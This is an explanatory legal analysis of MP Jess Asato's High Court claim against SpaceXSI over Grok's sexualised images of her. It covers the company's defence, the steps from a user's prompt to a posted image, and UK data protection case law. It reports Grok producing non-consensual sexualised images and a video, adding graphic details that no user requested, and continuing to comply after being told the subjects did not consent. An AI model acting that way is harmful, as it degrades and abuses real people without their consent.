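# SpaceXSI's argument that users, not the company, are responsible for the Grok images of Jess Asato

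## The lawsuit and what SpaceXSI's defence says

Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament, is suing the company that makes Grok, an AI chatbot that also generates images and video. In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok for sexualised pictures of her, and Grok produced them, along with a video of men preparing to assault her. The case is in the High Court in London. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI), denies liability, arguing in part that it did not decide what the users typed.

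SpaceXSI's broader argument is that whoever typed the request, not the company that built and ran Grok, is legally responsible for the image. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, treated the dispute as one over whether the user or the company that built Grok is the image's author, and noted that UK courts had not yet settled the question. They still have not, and no judge has ruled on any part of Asato's claim.

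### Asato, Grok and a company with three names

Asato, who represents Lowestoft, in Suffolk, for the governing Labour Party, was one of many people targeted with sexualised Grok images. Elon Musk launched Grok in 2023, and his company advertised it as a chatbot with a "rebellious streak" that would answer questions most other AI systems refuse. According to Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case*, its image-generating feature arrived in December 2025. X users could request an image by addressing Grok in a post, and the request that spread that winter was as short as "hey @grok put her in a bikini". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, in the 11 days before the company restricted the feature to paying users.

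The defendant has changed its name twice. It was xAI when Grok made the images and when Asato sued, and her court papers name X.AI LLC. It then became SpaceXAI, and later SpaceXSI. The rocket company SpaceX owns both it and X. Headlines from the summer of 2026 about a claim against xAI refer to this case.

### The images of January 2026

JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* gives the fullest public account of Asato's particulars of claim, the document setting out the facts and legal grounds of her lawsuit. On 6 January, after X users had already used Grok to make sexualised images of large numbers of women and of children, Asato posted that undressing a woman by AI against her will was "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate". Around 11 January, users began asking Grok for similar images of her. On 12 January she posted that she had not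 consented and called what was happening "digital sexual abuse". She had therefore refused publicly on X within about a day of the first images, though this does not show whether anyone at the company saw her post then.

Some of the images put her in a bikini. In her particulars of claim, she singles out a video, made from a television interview she gave, that shows a group of men assaulting her. She says no user requested some of its details, such as the pulling up of her clothing. In a statement Reuters quoted in Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk’s xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026), her office described a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault", apparently the same one. If she is right about the unrequested details, the users' requests do not account for everything in the video.

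### What Asato claims and what she wants

Asato filed her claim on 3 June and announced it the next day. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said he supported her "100%". *Who answers for AI*, a note published that month by the law firm Slaughter and May, said it was believed to be the first English claim over non-consensual intimate deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). The firm could say little about the claim's legal content because the claim documents were not yet available. News outlets began reporting from the particulars of claim on 28 July. The claim, number KB-2026-002373, is in the Media and Communications List of the King's Bench Division, the part of the High Court that handles privacy and defamation disputes.

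Asato relies on two grounds, misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Misuse of private information is the English civil wrong of using or disclosing, without sufficient justification, information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Data protection law in Britain means the UK GDPR (the national version of the European Union's data protection regulation) and the Data Protection Act 2018. The press has sometimes conflated the two grounds. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), for example, reported that she cited misuse of private information "under the Data Protection Act". Judges developed misuse of private information, while Parliament enacted the data protection rules, and each ground has its own tests, so a defence that works against one may fail against the other.

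According to JURIST, Asato claims that SpaceXSI broke five articles of the UK GDPR, the data protection law. They cover the basic principles of lawful and fair processing (Article 5), the need for a lawful basis (Article 6), extra protection for sensitive data (Article 9), the right to object (Article 21) and the duty to build data protection into a system's design (Article 25). These claims depend on the company being a controller, the legal term for whoever decides, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. Asato says it was a controller both in designing, training and instructing Grok and in publishing the images.

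Asato accepts that users typed the prompts, and her case does not require her to show that they were blameless. She argues that Grok's ability to do what they asked was "a design choice by its creators", as she put it in Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*, and that the company must answer for that choice. Her lawyers point in particular to the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model. They say the company told Grok in it that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". The same prompt also included an instruction not to assist users who were clearly attempting crimes, according to a Reuters report that GDN Online carried.

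Asato's complaint is about the design of a machine, but it relies on privacy and data protection law, partly because few other laws are available. Britain has no statute specific to AI, and Lucie Audibert, one of Asato's solicitors at the law firm AWO, told Computer Weekly that the Online Safety Act, the main British law on harmful online content, gives victims no right of their own to sue. Asato's lawyers say that no earlier case has applied privacy and data protection law to an AI developer in this way.

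She asks the court for:

- a declaration, which is a formal ruling that what the company did was unlawful;
- damages, including aggravated damages, which compensate for extra distress caused by the way a defendant behaved;
- compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR;
- a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

The compliance order is the most ambitious item. In June, Asato's side loosely described it as an order to obey UK law. Under the particulars, the company would have to delete every copy of the images and "implement effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can neither generate images of her nor train on her data. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, described the July request as a sharpening of the June claim. The company could pay damages without changing Grok, but this order would oblige it to alter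 the product.

### The defence

SpaceXSI's defence, its written answer to the particulars, is dated 29 October 2026. The full text is not public. The only public account of it is a Reuters report of 20 November, which Claims Journal ran as *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The report gives two short quotations, some paraphrase and Asato's description. The particulars are only a little easier to obtain. *UK lawmaker Asato seeks court order to stop xAI’s Grok generating deepfakes* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, had a court filing attached, but only for subscribers.

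Reuters reported that SpaceXSI denies breaking data protection law, arguing in part that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

SpaceXSI's statement that it did not "determine" users' prompts is narrower than a claim that users are responsible for the images, which are what Asato is suing over. Turning a prompt into an image involved the company's model, its standing instructions and, on Asato's account, software that rewrote users' requests. Even if SpaceXSI chose none of the users' words, the question of who decided what the images would look like remains open. The word "determine" also looks deliberate, because a controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing. The statement therefore reads like one step in an argument that SpaceXSI was not the controller for these particular images, or not for the part of the process that users supplied.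 Reuters introduced the statement with "including", which suggests that the company gave other reasons that went unreported.

The reported passages also don't show SpaceXSI telling the court that users are liable to Asato, or that a user's responsibility rules out the company's, though it may well argue both elsewhere in the document. For now, readers have to infer the full user-responsibility argument from one reported clause. Treating the two as the same would be unfair to the company, because the narrower claim may be true. It would also be too generous, because even if that claim is true, it doesn't answer most of Asato's case.

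The company has blamed a user more directly in the United States, where in July it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, observed that the company was at the same time being sued by plaintiffs who argued that it was responsible. Suing a user does not amount to claiming that only users are responsible, since two parties can be at fault for the same image.

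SpaceXSI reportedly makes a different argument on privacy. The company says it removed the AI-generated images of Asato that breached its terms, including the chloroform video. Its lawyers argue that "reasonable and sensible persons" would see the images it left up as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", and that Asato therefore has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Audibert had anticipated this argument, telling Computer Weekly that the legal dispute would probably depend on whether a deepfake is an image of the victim at all. Her side's answer was that making a picture look exactly like someone, in order to degrade her, is a misuse of her private information.

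SpaceXSI's argument that the images are obvious fiction does not depend on who prompted Grok. If it succeeds, neither the users nor the company misused private information, because the images contained none. If it fails, SpaceXSI still has to explain why it was not responsible for the misuse, presumably by arguing again that the users were. Reuters did not report whether the defence includes that argument.

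The quoted passage is about the images that SpaceXSI left online, so it may not address the video. Reuters opened its report with a broader version of the argument, that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy, and SpaceXSI may mean that to cover the video too. If not, its reported answer on the video, the worst item in the case, is that it took it down. That is a fairly weak answer by itself. A company's terms are its own rules for users, so saying that an image broke them neither admits nor denies that it broke the law, and removing it does not undo what happened beforehand. Asato made much the same point in June, when she told the Associated Press that recalling a faulty car does nothing about the harm it has already caused. The two sides also seem to disagree about what has been removed. AWO said in June that it had secured the removal of the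 offending images, while SpaceXSI now says that it chose to leave others up.

Finally, SpaceXSI says that Asato is not entitled to the order requiring technical measures. Its reasons have not come out.

### "Both ways"

Asato responded in a statement on 19 November that SpaceXSI "wants to have it both ways". She said the company admits building the model, rewriting users' requests and adding graphic details of its own, gathering pictures online, and using an account under its control to post what Grok made. Yet she said it also claims to be "a neutral bystander without legal responsibility".

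These are Asato's descriptions of SpaceXSI's defence. Reuters quoted no passage from it that supports any of the four, and "neutral bystander" is her phrase. A claimant has reason to state the other side's concessions broadly. For example, "rewrote user requests" might reflect an admission that Grok's software automatically expands prompts, but not that it added the details Asato complains of in her video.

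If she has described the defence accurately, the admissions would help her a great deal. A defendant in an English civil case must state which of the claimant's allegations it admits, which it denies and which it leaves the claimant to prove, and the claimant need not prove what the defendant admits. Audibert had said that Asato's team had "very limited information" about how Grok works, because AI companies disclose so little. An admission about rewriting would provide some of that information from the company itself. It would also weaken the sentence about prompts, because SpaceXSI may not have determined what users typed, but if its software added to their words, part of what the image model received did not come from users.

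Still, a company can admit all those facts and deny liability without contradicting itself, because it can accept what happened and dispute how the law applies to it. The charge of inconsistency holds only if the legal tests for liability depend on building, rewriting, collecting and publishing.

Asato made her statement to the press. As of early December 2026, she has published no formal reply to the defence, and neither side has announced a hearing date.

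## How a user's request became an image published by Grok

SpaceXSI's sentence about prompts concerns what users typed, but several other things had to happen before a picture appeared on X. In a typical request that winter, a user found a photograph of a woman on X, replied to it and asked Grok to put her in a bikini. The table numbers the steps in this process from zero because the company did part of the work before any user was involved. "Documented" means that reporters, researchers or the company have described the step publicly, "pleaded" means that Asato alleges it in her court papers, and "unknown" means that nobody outside the company can check it.

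| Step | What happens | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company trains the model and writes the system prompt | The company | Documented in outline; the wording in force in January is pleaded |
| 1 | A user types the request | The user | Documented |
| 2 | Grok's software fetches the photograph | Usually the user, by choosing which photograph to reply to | Documented for ordinary replies; unknown for Asato |
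| 3 | The software rewrites the request | The company, if it set the rewriting instructions | Asato says the company admits rewriting; the details are unknown |
| 4 | The image model generates the picture | The company built the model, but no person picks each detail | Documented; the unrequested details in Asato's video are pleaded |
| 5 | Filters pass or block it | The company | The January restrictions are documented; the settings on 11 January are unknown |
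| 6 | The Grok account posts the result | The user sets it off; the company made posting automatic | Documented |
| 7 | The post stays online | The company, X or both | Partly documented |

### Training and the system prompt

Training (step 0) determines what the model can draw. Developers give an image model very large numbers of pictures with descriptions, and from these it learns which things usually appear together. It is not known how much sexual material SpaceXSI's training pictures included, or whether any of them showed Asato.

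The software adds the system prompt to every user's request, so a single line in it can affect millions of answers. Asato's lawyers quote the line about "no restrictions" on adult or offensive content and an instruction to "assume good intent". According to JURIST, they say these lines led Grok to process requests that other chatbots would refuse. GDN Online quoted another line from the court papers, which lifted restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes".

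None of the quoted lines mentions real people, and SpaceXSI could say that it wrote them with stories and invented characters in mind. It could also say that it told Grok not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". But that instruction gave someone in Asato's position little protection, because a user who asks for a bikini picture is not clearly committing a crime, especially to a model that must assume good intent. In January, the English offence of creating a non-consensual intimate image was not yet in force, although sharing one was already a crime.

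*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women, notes that SpaceXSI publishes system prompts for Grok. Both sides can therefore check the wording in the particulars against a public text. The published prompts don't show which version was running around 11 January, or whether the image-editing part of the system ever received that wording. A chat model and an image model can be separate software, so a permissive instruction to one may not reach the other.

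The company itself has provided better evidence that such instructions change what Grok posts. In July 2025, after Grok had posted hate speech on X, the Grok account published an explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025). According to the explanation, the company ran tests that removed parts of the system to see what changed ("ablations"), and traced the behaviour to three lines of Grok's instructions. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another, about following the tone of a thread, had led Grok to match earlier posts instead of refusing "unsavory requests".

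In that episode, the company explained Grok's output as the joint result of what users wrote and its own instructions to the model. Asato makes much the same argument about her images, although the episode involved text rather than pictures and those instructions are not the lines in her papers.

The company also decided how sexual Grok should be and what its settings would do. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* described a deliberately provocative chatbot with a "spicy" setting for images and video. McGlynn and colleagues recount that in August 2025 a journalist chose that setting and asked for a picture of a famous singer at a festival, without mentioning nudity, and Grok returned nudes.

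Asato alleges in her claim that the company weakened earlier safety filters. Computer Weekly cited a CNN report that Musk, "unhappy about over-censoring", had asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's restrictions, and that three members of the safety team left soon afterwards. Devin Kim, a former engineer who is suing the company for wrongful dismissal, alleges that he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety before he left in September 2025. His allegations concern unlawful acts in general, not the image feature.

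Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, traced the use of the Grok account to make sexually explicit images of real people back to the summer of 2025. The feature behind the January surge, which let X users alter real photographs, launched on 29 December, according to The Independent. By then users had been abusing Grok in this way for months, so SpaceXSI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the requests that followed.

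### From the user's words to the picture

The user decides at step 1, and nothing public contradicts SpaceXSI's sentence. McGlynn and colleagues, severe critics of the company, agree that users are responsible for their requests, which they make knowing that Grok will almost certainly post the result on X. The company's acceptable use policy forbids "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and its policies make users responsible for outputs. McGlynn and colleagues object that this treats an abusive image purely as a user's breach of the terms, when the chatbot has also failed to refuse the request.

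The software then needs a picture to work from (step 2). BGR's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Is Facing Potential Bans* described the ordinary method, in which someone tags Grok in a reply to another person's selfie and asks for a change. In that case, the user chooses the photograph. But Grok can also search X and the web, so it might be able to find a picture of a named person without the user supplying one.

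This matters because Asato says the company admits it "pulled images from across the internet". The phrase could describe a search of that kind, but it could equally describe the collection of training data at step 0, which would leave open who picked the source pictures of her. Nobody has said publicly whether a user supplied the interview footage used to make the video of her.

Prompt rewriting (step 3) bears most directly on what SpaceXSI says about prompts. People tend to type a few words, while image models often do better with long descriptions, so many services have a language model expand the request first. If someone asks for a dog on a beach, the image model may receive a paragraph about a golden retriever, wet sand and evening light, without the user knowing that these details were added. If the request is for a woman in a bikini, the same process might add a harmless detail such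 as a sunny background, or it might add a pose and a state of undress.

According to Asato, the company admits rewriting requests in a way that added graphic details. The instructions the software was given for rewriting them are unknown, and so is the rewritten text for any image of her. Comparing that text with the user's words and the finished video would show whether the company's software added a detail when it rewrote the request, or whether the detail first appeared when the image model drew the scene. If SpaceXSI kept such records, Asato's lawyers can ask for them during disclosure, when each side must reveal relevant documents to the other.

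At step 4, the image model uses the words and the photograph to generate a new picture. It has to fill in whatever the request left out, so every generated image contains things the user didn't ask for. Asato's complaint is about the kind of thing added to her video, so the presence of unrequested content is, by itself, weak evidence against SpaceXSI.

McGlynn and colleagues describe the same pattern in images of other women. When users asked for bikinis or underwear, Grok sometimes produced nudes or added sexual details unprompted. Some of these additions turned a picture that was non-consensual but lawful into an unlawful one. They call such cases "chatbot-driven" abuse, in which the chatbot initiates the harm, as distinct from abuse in which it helps a user carry out a plan. They attribute these cases to the model drawing on patterns in its data about what people usually want from pictures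 of women, and to its designers building in too few guardrails.

The label is a little strong for a user who asked for a sexualised picture and received a more explicit one, because that user started the process. McGlynn and colleagues accept this, and say that they are not absolving either users or developers. They give examples of unrequested content but do not measure how common it was. They also allow that a chatbot may act in ways its designers did not wholly foresee, so SpaceXSI could reply that nobody at the company chose the details Grok added. Even if that is true, the user did not choose them either, and only the company was in a position to change the system that produced them.

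### How much got through the filters

Filters (step 5) can block a request before the model generates an image, or check the image before it is posted. They let through more than 4.4 million images that the Grok account posted on X between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to a count in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) based on data from an analytics company. Interest had risen sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

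The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had publicly posted on X, and classified the sample with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group applied that share to the full set of images to reach its estimate of 3,002,712.

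A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate the main figure with a sampling error of only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it is based on just 101 pictures in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition is a bigger source of doubt, because the group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, along with people in sexual positions. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports the group's caution that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined who had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who were happy to appear in a bikini. Without the prompts, the estimate also cannot separate the sexual content users requested from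 what Grok added. It excludes the images of Asato, which date from after the sample period.

The general scale is hard to dispute because other counts are similar. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center's figure for women was almost two million over 11 days.

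Paul Bouchaud, of the research group AI Forensics, studied Grok images from a slightly earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of them showed people in "minimal attire". Bouchaud also identified more than 350 public figures among the people depicted, about a third of them political figures. Not all of those pictures were sexual, but users were already making images of politicians with Grok before they made images of Asato.

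### What the company changed in January

The company restricted the feature twice within a week. On 8 January (9 January in some accounts) it limited image generation through the Grok account on X to paying subscribers, and Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell significantly. The company presented the paywall as a way to ensure that people who abused Grok "can be held accountable", which already directed attention towards users. On 14 January it added technical restrictions. In a statement released the next day, quoted in Woman & Home's *Are you at risk of being 'digitally stripped'?*, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

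Users began requesting the images of Asato between the two restrictions. By then, only paying customers should have been able to make pictures through Grok's account on X, and the block on this type of edit came about three days later. Asato also pleads that the company put "spicy mode" behind a subscription around 9 January. If the images were made through the X account, the company already knew what users were doing to photographs of women and had limited the feature to subscribers instead of switching it off. SpaceXSI could fairly reply that it was still working on a better fix and that less than a week passed between the two restrictions.

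The second restriction is the best public evidence on who controlled the pictures. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis after it took effect, though it would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A request that had worked a fortnight earlier could now fail because the company had changed Grok's settings.

Those settings did not cover Grok's own app and website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people. The company also said it was blocking images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", so the protection depended partly on the user's location.

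In early February, Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people, even when users explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent, according to Claims Journal. Such a warning removes any basis for assuming that the user has good intent. The company did not address Reuters' detailed questions. Asato claims that other chatbots would refuse such requests. If she proves this, SpaceXSI could hardly argue that refusing them was technically impossible.

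NBC reported in April that people were still using Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. The June finding is about what Grok continued to host (step 7), and old images can stay online after a filter has improved.

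SpaceXSI blames determined users for the failures. The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued it and related companies on 23 November. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company's reply that people who had tried to make such material broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said it had promptly tightened protections "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people". The two states argue that the choices made in building Grok led to the images, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). No court has made a finding on either account.

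SpaceXSI has a good point when a user disguised a request to get past a filter, because the user deliberately evaded a restriction the company had chosen to impose. Its argument is much weaker when the user simply asked for an image of a woman in a bikini, which required no disguise in early January. The company also accepts that it helps determine which requests succeed, because it describes protections that block some of them.

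### Publication, and the posts that stayed up

In Grok's app or on its website, a user can generate a picture in private and then decide whether to share it. On X, the Grok account posted the picture itself, in public (step 6). The user knew this would happen and triggered it by asking, but the company had made publication automatic. McGlynn and colleagues conclude that the service was no "passive intermediary", because it made the image as well as circulating it. That is right as a description of the mechanics, since users of an ordinary social network upload pictures they have made elsewhere.

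It is less certain which company made the decisions at this point. SpaceXSI, which Asato is suing, is a separate company from X Corp., and Oregon sued both companies and their parent. Conger and colleagues attributed the January restrictions to X. SpaceXSI could therefore argue that X Corp. made some of the decisions about filtering, publishing and removal. That argument would be harder to maintain if, as Asato says, SpaceXSI admits controlling the account that published the pictures.

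Leaving a post online (step 7) differs from the earlier steps because someone at the company may have looked at the particular picture. When SpaceXSI removed some images of Asato and left others up, it must have known whom they showed, and its choice of which to leave up was not determined by any user's prompt.

### Which steps the sentence about prompts covers

SpaceXSI denies that it determined users' prompts. That denial applies to step 1 and, read generously, to the choice of photograph at step 2, where a user replied to a particular picture. It does not address Asato's case on the system prompt, the rewriting, the unrequested details, the filters, the publication or the posts left online, though the rest of the defence may.

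SpaceXSI can correctly add that there would have been no image of Asato without a user's request, but there would also have been none if the filters had refused that request, as they mostly did for bikini pictures on X a few days later. A stronger point in the company's favour is that steps 2 to 6 apparently ran without any staff involvement, so nobody at SpaceXSI may have known that Grok was making pictures of Asato or decided to make them. But the company had decided in advance how its software would treat any photograph and any request, from any user. SpaceXSI's denial under data protection law depends in part on whether such general decisions make it responsible for what the software did with her picture.

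## Data protection law: who decided how her data was used

The UK GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how personal data is used. SpaceXSI decided how Grok would treat pictures of people in general, but apparently never decided to make pictures of Asato. The High Court will have to rule on whether the general decision is enough to make the company a controller of her data. Judges have answered similar questions about search engines, web pages and classified adverts.

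### Whether a false picture of someone is her personal data

Article 4 of the UK GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a recognisable picture of someone. In *Ryneš* (2014), about a man whose home security camera also filmed the street, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a recorded image is personal data if it makes it possible to identify the person. Processing means almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing or altering it and making it available to others.

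Part of Asato's case therefore does not depend on whether a fake counts as personal data. The video started from a genuine television interview, and Grok's software processed her personal data when it took in and altered that footage, even if no viewer believed the result.

It is less certain that the finished images are personal data. In answer to the privacy claim, SpaceXSI argues that viewers would recognise the pictures it left online as fictitious, and it may say the same here. It would then have to show that a picture of Asato is not information relating to her because it is false. That would be difficult, because the CJEU reads "relating to" broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, because information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A sexualised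 picture of Asato shows her face, and her lawyers say its purpose was to degrade her. The UK GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, which would make no sense if false information fell outside the law.

*Russmedia* (2025), a more recent CJEU ruling, concerned an advert falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services. Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the Court treated the implied claim about her sex life as sensitive data "whether or not the claim was true". SpaceXSI could answer that whoever placed the advert wanted readers to believe it, while nobody expected viewers to believe Grok's pictures. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has been cautious about deepfakes. It wrote in its *Response to the consultation series on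 generative AI* (2024) that data protection law can apply to making and spreading them "in some cases", and that other laws were relevant too. Asato still has the better argument, because the definition in Article 4 does not depend on whether anyone believes the information.

### The argument that the user was the controller

Article 4 defines a controller as whoever determines "the purposes and means" of processing, alone or jointly with others. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a 2024 consultation paper, shortens this to the "why" and the "how". A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, following its instructions, and has far fewer duties.

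SpaceXSI's strongest argument is that the user made all the decisions that matter. The user chose Asato, wanted to humiliate her and described the picture. The company had no interest in her, and its terms prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so it can argue that the images served a purpose it had expressly rejected. On this view, Grok was a general tool like photo-editing software, and few would call the maker of such software the controller of every picture its customers alter.

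An English case gives this argument some support. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor with a grudge against his employer, the supermarket chain Morrisons, posted the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The High Court held in 2017, under the data protection act then in force, that Skelton, not Morrisons, was the controller of the data he disclosed. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable as his employer either. A person who uses an organisation's data for private revenge can therefore become the controller in its place.

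The company can also argue that if running a chatbot makes its owner the controller of whatever users ask for, the owner needs a legal justification for handling information about every person any user mentions. Developers made a related point in the ICO's consultation, saying that the businesses and consumers using their models were chiefly responsible for the accuracy of the output because those users "solely define the purpose". A respondent from the financial sector disagreed, saying that developers were still primarily accountable for quality even if they could not foresee every use.

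The comparison with editing software is weak, because a program on someone's own computer can alter a picture without sending it to the program's maker. Grok received the photograph, altered it and, on X, published the result. The comparison with Morrisons is also weak, because Skelton copied and published the payroll file himself, and Morrisons had not built a service that published people's payroll details on request.

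SpaceXSI would also struggle to argue that it was the user's processor. Under Article 28, a processor that starts determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. SpaceXSI's software added graphic details that no user had requested, so the company was not just following users' instructions. Its terms make users responsible for outputs, but in the ICO's view a company's role depends on who has "genuine, real-life influence and control", regardless of the contract.

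A simpler problem with the sentence about prompts is that it concerns what the prompts contain, while the legal test concerns the purposes and means of using personal data. A company can leave the content of prompts entirely to other people and still decide why and how its own service uses personal data.

### European rulings on data that other people supplied

Google lost on this point in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, complained that searches for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. Google argued that it had no control over what other people's web pages contained, and that its software did not distinguish personal data from other data. An advocate general, who advises the CJEU before it rules, largely accepted this, but the Court disagreed. It held that Google was a controller even though it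 had not written the pages, because it determined the purposes and means of its own activity of finding, indexing and ranking them.

SpaceXSI's sentence about prompts closely resembles the argument Google lost. But the same ruling could also help SpaceXSI, because the Court required a search engine to comply only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court explained that a search engine applies the ban on processing sensitive data by carrying out a check when the person concerned asks for a link to be removed. SpaceXSI could accept that it was a controller and argue that it, too, had to act only after a complaint. That argument's weakness is that a search engine links to pages that already exist, whereas Grok made the pictures, so the company had far more power to prevent them.

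The CJEU extended joint control in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018). A German training company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed tracking files on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. The Court held that the company was a controller jointly with Facebook, even though it never saw any visitor's personal data, because it had helped to determine the purposes and means of the processing by creating the page and setting the criteria for the statistics. It would therefore help SpaceXSI little to show that its staff had not seen a picture of Asato before Grok posted it. The Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

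*Fashion ID* (2019) limited joint control. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The CJEU held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. SpaceXSI can rely on this to deny control over decisions that only the user made. By the same reasoning, a user who controls the request does not control operations that only the company designed.

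These four rulings, from *Google Spain* to *Fashion ID*, bind the High Court because of their date, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. Woods explains that CJEU decisions made up to 31 December 2020 remain precedent in Britain, while UK courts "may have regard to" later ones but need not follow them.

*Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, is therefore only persuasive, but its facts are the closest to Asato's. In 2018 an unidentified user placed the false advert on a Romanian online marketplace, with the woman's photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court found for the company, which it saw as a mere host of other people's content. The CJEU held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advert.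 According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the advert became accessible to internet users "only as a result of the online marketplace".

The official summary in *CJEU Case C-492/23*, an entry in the case database of the EU's fundamental rights agency, refers to "joint control with user advertisers", so the user was a controller too. Woods explains that, under the Court's test, a company may be a controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so takes part in determining the purposes and means. The company and the user do not have to make their decisions together. The facts that counted against the marketplace included its terms, which let it copy, modify and distribute users' content, and its decision to accept anonymous adverts.

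Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principles in it, only a consistent application of older cases. If that is right, a British judge could reach the same result from the earlier rulings that bind British courts. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) calls the decision controversial and says it can be read broadly or narrowly. Woods notes that the decision relied on the sensitivity of the data, and that it is unclear how many of the facts the Court listed must be present before a service becomes a controller.

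Asato does not need the broadest reading, because Grok produced the image as well as publishing it. The Romanian marketplace only published an advert whose text and photographs came from others. SpaceXSI's best answer is that a marketplace exists to publish adverts about people and goods, whereas an image generator has many uses that involve no real person.

### The test applied to each step

*Fashion ID* requires a court to look at each operation separately. The table does this for the numbered steps that turned a user's request into an image on X. The answers are assessments of the arguments, and several could change depending on facts that only SpaceXSI knows.

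| Step | Who was probably the controller | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Training and system prompt | SpaceXSI, for any training data about her | Nobody outside the company knows whether the training data included her |
| 1. The request | The user, for choosing her and what to ask | SpaceXSI may separately control what it does with stored requests |
| 2. Fetching the photograph | The user and SpaceXSI | If Grok found the picture by itself, the user's share is smaller |
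| 3. Rewriting | SpaceXSI | The rewriting instructions, if they only passed on the user's meaning |
| 4. Generation | SpaceXSI, probably with the user | A finding that SpaceXSI acted only on the user's instructions |
| 5. Filters | SpaceXSI | Proof that X ran them |
| 6. Publication | SpaceXSI and the user, perhaps with X | Who controlled the Grok account |
| 7. Continued availability | SpaceXSI, X or both | Who could remove the posts |

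The answers for steps 2 to 6 depend mainly on how generally a court describes the purpose of the processing. A court could describe it as humiliating Asato, which was the user's purpose, or as providing an image service that attracted users and subscribers, which was the company's. The older cases favour the more general description. The CJEU looked at the purpose of Google's search service, even though Google had no interest in Costeja González's debts. The early January paywall also makes a commercial purpose easier to prove.

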